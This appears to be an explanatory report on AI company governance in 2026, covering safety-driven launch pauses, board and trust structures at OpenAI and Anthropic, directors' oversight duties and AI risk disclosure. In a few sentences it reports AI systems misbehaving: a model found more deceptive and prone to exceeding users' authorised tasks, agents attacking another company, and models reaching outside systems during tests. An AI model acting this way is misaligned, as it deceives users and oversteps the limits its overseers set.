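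OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when it was almost ready to launch. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, an explanation given by Saachi Jain, who had taken over the safety teams in July. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. A poor safety result could therefore still prevent a launch two months after OpenAI put its safety teams under research. OpenAI has not said whether Jain's teams persuaded reluctant executives or everyone agreed, so the case does not show how much power those teams have in a dispute.

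In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, scientists mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so OpenAI went without a new flagship model for a few weeks.

Anthropic's decision is the most interesting of the four because no accident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment methods and the security of its model weights. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies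 are rarely more than a few months apart.

### Six weeks or three days?

By contrast, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies how AI might develop, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. The small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can continue smaller experiments during the delay and use what they learn when the big run starts, and other developers have not changed their schedules.

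A company's decision to delay can be strong evidence that its executives are willing to make sacrifices and still do very little to slow the technology down. If the company has a three-month lead, a six-week delay gives up half of it, which its executives would certainly notice. But the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives, because that depends on the whole industry and on research that continues during the delay.

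An estimate in days also leaves out how Anthropic intended to use the delay. If it makes its weights much harder to steal before the next model exists, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same date. The AI Futures Project calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Its forecasters therefore had some reason to estimate a small effect. But even if their estimate were ten times too low, dangerous capabilities would be postponed by less than the six weeks Anthropic announced.

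### Weaker promises to pause

The companies were promising less in writing even as their executives accepted more delays in practice. Anthropic dropped most of its promise to pause even if competitors did not in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that it might not adopt its own protocols unless others adopted similar ones.

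The companies argue that one company stopping alone would not make anyone much safer. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, relays Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation the world needs. A page from Fudan University describes an alternative, a pause that takes effect only if well-resourced developers in several countries stop together and can verify that the others have stopped. Such an agreement would protect every participant from falling behind, but none exists yet.

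According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, however, Altman told the Council on 23 September 2026 that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again, and that a competitive race was no reason for rash decisions. This is hard to reconcile with the clause in OpenAI's own framework, unless he meant that the company would never use it. A speech also binds the company far less than a published framework, which California law requires a large developer to follow.

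One argument for weaker promises is that nobody in 2023 could know exactly which tests would matter in 2026, so a rigid commitment might stop harmless work while missing a real danger. Another is that a company that dreads its own rule may interpret the test results so that the rule never applies. An honest statement of what the company will do is then more useful to outsiders than an impressive pledge it intends to avoid keeping.

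The Astra case nevertheless suggests that written rules have some effect. OpenAI had committed to stop at the Critical threshold, and it did slow Astra down. The rule meant that executives would have had to justify carrying on, instead of someone inside the company having to persuade them to stop. OpenAI then announced that it would rewrite the framework. If the new version keeps an automatic halt now that the company knows what it gives up by halting, that will be better evidence of commitment than the original promise, which required no sacrifice at the time.

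Anthropic's November delay, by contrast, depended entirely on its leaders' judgement. They chose how long it would last, the conditions for starting again and what to tell the public. Different leaders, or the same ones in a worse competitive position, could decide otherwise without breaking any promise. In the same essay, Amodei still describes a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

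### What else could explain a pause?

Executives have other reasons to delay a model, most obviously to protect the company, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish these from concern about safety. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July, any further escape could have brought lawsuits, angry customers and stricter regulation, so its pauses in August and September would have made sense even to a chief executive who cared only about OpenAI.

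Staff were also pressuring the company. Johannes Heidecke, Joshua Achiam and Sandhini Agarwal, who had all led safety or mission teams at OpenAI, had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. If he is right, scarce specialists have some influence over launch dates even without a formal veto, at least while they can easily find work elsewhere.

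Some online commentators quoted by 刘 wondered whether the August pause was marketing, or whether companies would start to blame safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI did have bad news to explain. Its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it had fallen behind Anthropic. However, a two-week pause also does more harm to a company that is trying to catch up. There is no direct evidence that poor results were the real reason for the pause.

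GPT-6.1 Astra is a weak test for a different reason. An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would soon have complained. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the decision to a carmaker's refusal to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a good argument for OpenAI's decision, but it also means that a purely commercial company might have done the same. A much harder test for the executives would be a model that customers loved but that made it easier to build a weapon.

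A shortage of compute could also explain Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining. Pretraining occupies a huge number of chips for a long time, and a company that cannot serve all its customers might be glad to postpone it. Anthropic could address this suspicion by publishing how it used the chips during those weeks. If most of them served paying customers, the delay may have cost it very little.

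The movement of staff is harder to explain by a shortage of chips. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. A shortage gives a company some reason to reassign researchers who cannot run experiments, but alignment researchers need chips too. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its models reached outside systems during tests. That is a large number, but customers pay for reliability, so part of this was ordinary product work.

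David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, remarks in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI's risks but not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. The comparison is a little unfair, since postponing the sale would not by itself make a model safer. But executives who want the freedom to delay future models have a reason to be wary of public shareholders, who will expect growth.

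Executives' motives matter mainly because they help predict what executives will do next. A company that pauses to protect its reputation will probably pause again after the next public accident, but probably not when only its own staff know of a danger. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence from 2026 that executives will act even when no accident forces them to, although the company was also about to go public and had just called for an industry-wide slowdown.

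Anthropic may have made a bigger sacrifice four years earlier. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the public's attention. This is Anthropic's own account. Hardly anyone then foresaw how valuable a chatbot would be, so Anthropic's leaders may not have realised how much they were giving up, as they and their investors would today.

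## What can a board do, and what do boards do now?

The board of directors can replace a chief executive who refuses to delay a dangerous model. It also sets the chief executive's pay, approves the budget and the largest contracts, and can limit the risks that managers take. For example, an AI company's board might forbid launching a model while a severe finding from testers is unresolved, or guarantee testers a certain amount of compute for each new model.

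Directors depend on management for almost everything they know about the company. Most work part time and have other jobs, while executives draft the agenda, choose which test results to present and employ the people who produced them. Suppose a testing team asks for 400 chips, gets 150 and finishes half its planned tests. If the chief executive then tells the board that testing is complete, and the head of testing, who is in the room, doesn't object, the directors may not learn that half the tests weren't finished.

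Boards can get around this by meeting the head of risk without other executives present. A director can ask what the team requested, what it got and what it skipped. A director doesn't need technical knowledge to ask these questions, but has to know that the team exists and be willing to act on an awkward answer. If the chief executive still refuses to provide the chips, the board's strongest remaining option may be dismissal.

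### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a commercial subsidiary, and its investors, including Microsoft, had no vote on who sat on the board.

Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Many employees stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

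The case shows how little a board may know. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a concern about product safety. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

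This was therefore a test of whether a board can remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor want to keep, not whether it can stop a dangerous model. The board used its legal power to remove Altman, and he lost his job the same day. But the directors could not make the engineers stay, and Microsoft, the main investor, supplied most of OpenAI's computing power.

A board's formal powers may still matter. The directors barely explained their decision to staff, and they went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board with written evidence and a successor whom employees trusted might have prevailed. Altman also had to accept an investigation and stay off the board for several months. But a future board will face the same difficulty if employees own valuable shares and a competitor will hire them all.

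### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

Altman's dismissal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, the company agreed to leave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

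In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed, with conditions, not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The conditions are in the Delaware Department of Justice's press release *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

| Condition | Its limits |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | This lasts while the Foundation keeps a special class of shares, which its own board may give up |
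| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits | Somebody has to decide which matters count as safety |
| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's risk thresholds | The committee has to learn of the danger in time |
| The committee's chair is not a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and see the directors' papers | The chair has no vote there, and other committee members may sit on both boards |
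| The Foundation gives California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission | The state gets time to object, not a veto |

The committee's power over releases goes beyond what OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests. Under the framework, the chief executive's decision to launch stands unless directors intervene. The California memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, in line with existing practice. It does not specify whether the committee must approve each launch or only has the chance to object. The difference matters in a hurried launch, because a committee whose approval is required can delay it by asking for more time.

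The memorandum also requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, technology and other help that it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides. With that board's support, the committee could perhaps use this clause to obtain engineers and models for its own tests, instead of relying on what the company's executives choose to present. Few boards have such a right, and it may be more useful to the committee than the power to halt a release, since directors will rarely stop a model without evidence of their own.

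The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor of machine learning, so the committee has at least one member who can judge technical evidence. But the conditions require only two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, to stay off the company's board. The rest may sit on both boards, so the same people may plan the company's growth and judge whether it is growing too fast. California's remedy is yearly training for these directors on their separate duties, which seems weaker than appointing different people.

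Critics doubt that the Foundation will ever use its powers. One critic, Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal is arguably a counterexample, though not an encouraging one. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* reports that Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organise letters against the restructuring, still saw some good in the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety matters.

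The attorneys general can enforce the conditions. Senior managers must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter, disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither party can end the agreement alone. OpenAI could still ask the states to change the agreement. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might do so if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

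### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

Anthropic has no parent nonprofit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares that divide control between an outside trust and the founders.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
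| F (one share) | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |

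Public shareholders cannot win a general vote against the founders. If every holder of Class A shares opposes a merger that the founders want, the founders still win by 50.1% to 49.9%, and issuing more shares does not change this. The founders' control does not depend on their wealth either. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, so together they own roughly a tenth of it. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would leave the founders with about 2% of the company but still 50.1% of the vote.

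However, at least four of the seven founders must agree on how to cast the Class F vote, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, therefore need the support of two of the other five. If no majority forms, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days.

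The Trust has no vote on general matters, but it controls most seats on the board. If the Trust's directors conclude that Amodei is launching models too quickly, they can outvote the founders' directors and appoint another chief executive. The founders cannot use their 50.1% to remove those directors, because that vote covers only the remaining seats. The Trust itself cannot stop a launch. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they have to work through the directors they choose.

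Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. This would explain why employees, who already own ordinary shares, also receive a class of shares with votes but no economic rights. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. The prospectus's cover limits their votes to "certain limited matters" without listing those matters.

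If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic has turned the pressure that OpenAI's staff applied in 2023 into a formal vote. A vote is less destructive than a threat by the whole workforce to resign, and employees know far more about the models than the trustees do. Many also joined because they worry about AI. But employees own shares whose value may fall if the Trust slows the company down. The trustees do not have this conflict of interest. Anthropic says they hold no equity and take no share of its profits.

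Later amendments have kept this division of power. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, describes the same powers for the Trust, the founders and the employees. The only change to the share classes was that Anthropic would create the employee shares immediately before the sale instead of when it was complete. Anthropic's stock began trading that month, after the company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

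### How independent is the Trust?

The Trust's power has grown slowly. In 2023 it could elect one of five directors, and that number was due to rise to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), which the lawyers who designed the Trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined.

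The Trust had lost that majority by early October. It had four of the board's seven seats, but one was vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists three sitting directors from the Trust and three elected by other shareholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive broke ties, so while the seat was empty Amodei could have settled any vote that split evenly between the two groups. The November amendment still entitles the Trust to a majority of the board's "authorized members", which counts vacant seats as well as filled ones. The Trust therefore has to fill its vacancies promptly if it wants to use its power. In late October, one of the five trustee positions was also empty.

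A more basic question is who can abolish or change the Trust. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained years ago that shareholders could apparently overrule the Trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune reported that, before the share sale, a supermajority of investors could terminate it. loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders can therefore work out most of the voting rules, but not the rule for terminating the Trust, which might matter most in a serious conflict.

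The choice of trustees is also open to criticism. Anthropic describes the Trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. In October, the four trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None had made a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

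On paper, Anthropic's trustees are better protected from financial pressure than OpenAI's directors, but OpenAI's committee has much more direct power over releases. To stop a release, Anthropic's Trust would have to replace directors, who would then have to instruct or replace the chief executive. This could take weeks, so the Trust is better suited to correcting the company's general direction than to stopping an imminent launch.

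Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its founders hold most of the general vote, so it does not need a majority of independent directors. Its prospectus lists its unusual governance as a risk factor because shareholders cannot steer the company, which may put its mission ahead of their profits.

### AI expertise on ordinary boards

Most companies have neither a trust nor a safety committee, and their boards oversee AI alongside everything else. How much these boards seem to know about AI depends on whether one counts the directors with AI expertise or asks executives how fluent their board is.

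A count of directors with expertise depends on what qualifies as expertise and on whether a director's biography mentions it. The share of directors who are experts can also be much lower than the share of boards that have one. For example, if 100 companies have ten directors each, and 30 of the 1,000 directors are experts who each sit on a different board, then 3% of directors are experts but 30% of boards have one.

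A survey of boards' AI fluency depends on executives' opinions, and one knowledgeable director can make a whole board seem fluent. Executives may also flatter their boards, or judge them fluent because directors ask enthusiastically about new AI products, even if no director ever asks who tests those products.

A board without expertise in AI would struggle to challenge a technical argument from management. Appointing one expert helps, but the other directors may then leave every question about AI to that person. Training the whole board is slower but probably more useful for companies that adopt AI, whose directors mainly need to know where the company uses it, what happens when it fails and who can switch it off. A frontier developer's board needs to know more, because it may have to decide whether the evidence that a model is safe is good enough.

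### The legal duty to oversee risk

Directors who ignore a serious risk can face a lawsuit. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed the relevant duty in a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid doctors illegally for referring patients. Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that directors break this duty if they completely fail to set up a system for reporting risks to the board, or if they have such a system and consciously ignore its reports.

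Both require bad faith, so a careless or mistaken director is not liable. The judge in the Caremark case called a claim of this kind "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company, not to people its products have injured. Courts dismiss most of these claims before trial.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings from tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and its minutes contained no sign that the warnings had reached it. Blue Bell replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers reported to directors on its general operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case continue because food safety was "mission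 critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and the board had made no real effort to monitor it. The parties later settled for $60 million.

A Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to appoint a director with safety experience. Neither case reached a trial, so no court finally decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

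Model safety is as central to a frontier developer as aircraft safety is to Boeing, so a board that never discussed it would be vulnerable to a shareholder lawsuit after an accident. But OpenAI has a safety committee, and Anthropic's board receives the company's Risk Reports, so a shareholder would struggle to claim that either company had no reporting system. The shareholder would instead need evidence that directors knew of a specific danger and deliberately did nothing.

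Such a claim is stronger if the company broke a law, because directors may not knowingly let their company act illegally. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, but a committee was responsible for it, and the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. AI accidents used to resemble that case, but since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. If a board learned that managers were skipping tests promised in the framework and let the managers continue, shareholders would have a much stronger case.

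The comparison with Blue Bell doesn't yet work for most companies that use AI, because AI isn't central enough to their business. A retailer that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements faces little risk. A lender that uses a model to decide who gets a loan faces more, because lending is its main business and discrimination laws apply to those decisions.

Anthropic's shareholders can also sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company need to own 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to bring such a suit. Someone harmed by a model cannot bring one unless they also own enough shares.

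The duty of oversight gives directors a strong reason to set up a committee, put AI on its agenda and keep minutes, but much less reason to spend more on risk work. If the head of testing tells the board that the team has 150 chips and needs 400, directors who consider the request and honestly decide that 150 are enough have probably met their legal duty, even if they turn out to be wrong.

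## When does a company classify an AI risk as material?

American law requires a company to describe its material risks in its prospectus and annual report. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Directors sign both documents, so the classification commits the board as well as the managers. The legal test protects people who buy and sell shares, so a danger to anyone else counts only if it could also cost those people money.

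### The reasonable investor

The definition comes from a dispute over a merger. National Industries had bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five nominees on its board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of TSC's assets to National. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the companies had left out facts about how much control National already had over TSC. An appeals court ruled that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

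In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that test as too easy to meet. It held that an omitted fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable ..." in deciding how to vote. The shareholder does not have to show that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. The Court reasoned that with a lower bar, managers afraid of lawsuits might bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

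This test works well for past events, but an AI accident may never happen. The U.S. Supreme Court considered uncertain events in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), after a company had publicly denied merger talks three times and then announced a merger. The Court held that whether such an event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude, "in light of the totality of the company activity". It refused to set a fixed threshold, such as agreement on a price. It pointed to signs of interest at the top of the company, including board resolutions and instructions to bankers, as evidence of how likely a merger was. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose board had spent three meetings on a danger would struggle to argue later that the danger was too unlikely to disclose.

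The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires companies to publish the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The rule, known as Item 105, also requires a concise explanation of how each risk affects the company, and a summary of at most two pages if the discussion runs to more than 15. Amendments in 2020 let companies decide for themselves what is material to investors, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Amends Disclosure Rules Regarding Business Description, Legal Proceedings, and Risk Factors*. The SEC hoped this would produce fewer generic warnings.

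### Who proposes, reviews and signs

Work on the risk factors usually begins with last year's text. Lawyers and finance staff read competitors' disclosures and ask department heads what has changed. At an AI company, the testers may know the most about what a model can do, but the lawyers will hear about it only if someone passes on the findings. A lawyer quoted on the website of the law firm Goodwin (2025) advises companies to build an AI governance programme before drafting disclosures, because staff are then more likely to flag an issue for a risk factor.

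Many companies send the draft to a disclosure committee, where lawyers, accountants and senior managers decide what is important enough to include. Outside lawyers and the board's audit committee normally read it too. Before a share sale, the banks that sell the shares also check the prospectus, since investors can sue the banks if it is misleading. Anthropic listed lawyers from two outside firms on the cover of its prospectus.

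The chief executive, the finance chief and a majority of the directors sign the filing. For annual reports, the chief executive and finance chief also personally certify that it contains no material falsehood. The SEC can ask for changes, but it does not vouch for the contents.

Nobody from the risk function has to sign the filing. If the head of testing thinks the draft plays down a danger, they must convince a lawyer or a director to change it. A company with a well-connected risk function will therefore probably produce more accurate risk factors. A company with a poor risk function can still produce long risk factors by copying from other companies.

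### A 1% chance of losing $50 billion

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year, and its staff believe there is a 1% chance each year that one of its AI agents causes an accident costing the company $50 billion. The expected loss is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million a year, which is 5% of earnings.

Accountants often use 5% as a starting point for judging whether an error in a company's accounts is material. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on that figure alone, and the Court set no figure in *Basic*. NYU School of Law's teaching chapter *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* raises the possibility of a threshold of $1 million, $10 million or some other amount, but leaves the question open because the Court did.

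An investor would also worry less about the average loss than about how large a single loss could be. The company could afford to lose $500 million every year, but a single loss of $50 billion would wipe out five years' earnings and might bankrupt it. The chance of at least one such accident within ten years is nearly 10%, so the company should almost certainly disclose this risk.

The answer becomes less obvious when the numbers change. The table keeps the loss at $50 billion and varies the other two.

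| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected yearly loss | Share of earnings of $10 billion | Share of earnings of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 1% | $500 million | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 25% | 2.5% |

Nobody can measure the probability of an accident that has never happened, so the testing team might honestly estimate 5% and the product team 0.1%. A jury would judge that probability only after an accident, and according to the NYU chapter, jurors who know an event happened may overestimate how likely it was beforehand. Lawyers know this, so they have a reason to disclose the risk even when they privately accept the lower estimate.

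Whether a risk is material depends as much on the company's size as on the risk's probability. The model is equally dangerous in the two right-hand columns, but it threatens a tenth as much of the larger company's earnings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, so it could reasonably decide that a danger is immaterial when a start-up with the same model would have to disclose it prominently.

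### Harms that shareholders do not bear

If an accident does $500 billion of damage but the company is worth only $50 billion, shareholders lose at most $50 billion because they are not liable for the company's debts. Victims, insurers and governments bear the other $450 billion. Shareholders would lose as much in an accident a tenth the size. If nobody can trace the harm to the company, they may lose nothing.

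A company can therefore apply the test correctly and still leave out a serious danger to the public. The European Union's sustainability reporting rules use a broader standard, called double materiality, which also requires a company to report its significant effects on people and the environment, regardless of how those effects change its profits. American securities law has no equivalent. Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation govern how its directors run the company, but they do not widen the definition of a risk factor.

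Expected-loss calculations do not work for human extinction. If a company treats the loss as infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-ten chance ranks the same as a one-in-a-trillion chance. If it limits the loss to the value of its shares, extinction counts as no worse than bankruptcy.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Dario Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) gives Anthropic's value in June as $965 billion. Even with the loss capped at the company's value, a 10% chance of losing all of it would be an expected loss of about $97 billion, which should far exceed the expected loss from any other risk in the prospectus.

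Yet an investor could do little with this information. Selling Anthropic's shares and buying a supermarket's would not protect them, because extinction would destroy both investments. On a very strict reading, the risk might not be material, since it gives no reason to prefer one share to another. No sensible lawyer would rely on that argument, because a smaller catastrophe could ruin one company without destroying the rest of the market. But the argument does show that a test for choosing investments is poorly suited to the worst outcomes. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (September 2026) asked how the lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would word a risk factor about ending civilisation, and tried drafting one.

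### How many companies disclose AI risks

The best-known count comes from the Conference Board, a business research group, which found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in their annual reports in 2023. The share was 58% in 2024, according to Vien's *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI* (2025). It was 72% by 15 August 2025, according to the Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, and 83% by December, according to its *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026). Some of the last increase may come from companies that file in the autumn.

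Other counts used different methods. *S&P 500's Automation Anxieties* (Greaves, 2025), written for the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, compared each company's risk factors with those in its previous report. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), from Maastricht University, searched the annual reports of all American public companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". For Bloomberg Law's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026), two consultants at the Brattle Group searched all sections of S&P 500 reports for AI terms. Deloitte and the University of Southern California examined 434 of the S&P 500 companies, according to Ho's *Majority of Large Companies Say They Have Material AI Risks, Report Says*.

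| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conference Board | S&P 500 companies that disclose an AI risk | 83% by December 2025 |
| Deloitte and USC | S&P 500 companies that disclose an AI risk | Over 60% in 2024 |
| Autonomy Institute | S&P 500 companies that added or expanded an AI risk | 76% by 1 May 2025 |
| Maastricht University | About 7,000 companies whose risk factors mention AI | 43% for 2024 |
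| Brattle Group | S&P 500 companies that mention AI anywhere in the report | 444 companies for 2024 |

The Autonomy Institute counted companies that added to what they said about AI, so a new sentence about hackers using AI would qualify a company, but five unchanged pages on AI would not. Its 76% figure in May is higher than the Conference Board's 72% in August, which would be impossible if both used the same definition of an AI risk, because any company that expands on a risk also discloses it. The Autonomy Institute probably counted passing references to AI within other risks, such as cyberattacks, that the Conference Board did not treat as separate AI risks.

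Maastricht's figure is lower mainly because it includes thousands of small companies. Many of them hardly use AI, and the SEC lets smaller companies leave risk factors out of their annual reports. Maastricht's 2024 figure also comes from reports about 2024, most of which companies filed in early 2025, so it should be compared with the Conference Board's figures for 2025, not its 58%.

Disclosure rose very fast after 2022 in every count. In the Maastricht data, the share of companies that listed AI among their risk factors rose sevenfold in two years. But the text was often brief, averaging 2.7 sentences on AI risk per company in 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it in the section that describes their business.

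### Which risks companies name

In the Conference Board's August 2025 count, 38% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a risk to their reputation from AI. Among these reputational risks, 45 companies cited AI projects failing to deliver what the company had promised, and 42 cited a chatbot or similar tool making mistakes in front of customers. Cybersecurity was the next most common risk, disclosed by 20% of companies. Companies also cited changing regulation (41) and intellectual property disputes (24).

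Reputation leads in company filings partly because so many kinds of failure can damage it. If an airline's chatbot leaks passengers' addresses, lawyers could describe the leak as a risk to privacy, security, legal compliance or reputation. When the Conference Board surveyed 130 executives for its later report, 58% named cybersecurity and data breaches among the most significant AI risks to their company, and 33% named privacy. Executives may therefore rank the risks differently from the way their companies' filings do.

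The Maastricht study produced a different ranking again. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues classified 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that legal risks received the most coverage, averaging 11 sentences per filing, followed by competition with 8. Reputation averaged only 2. The Conference Board counted companies, while the Maastricht study counted sentences, so a risk that many companies mention briefly ranks high in the first and low in the second.

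In the Maastricht sample, no company disclosed that AI might put people out of work, harm the environment or acquire dangerous capabilities. Greaves also found that companies rarely mentioned jobs, although the number citing biased AI rose from 70 to 146 in a year. The missing harms fall largely on people other than the company's shareholders, so one would expect companies to omit them under the legal test.

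### Anthropic's prospectus

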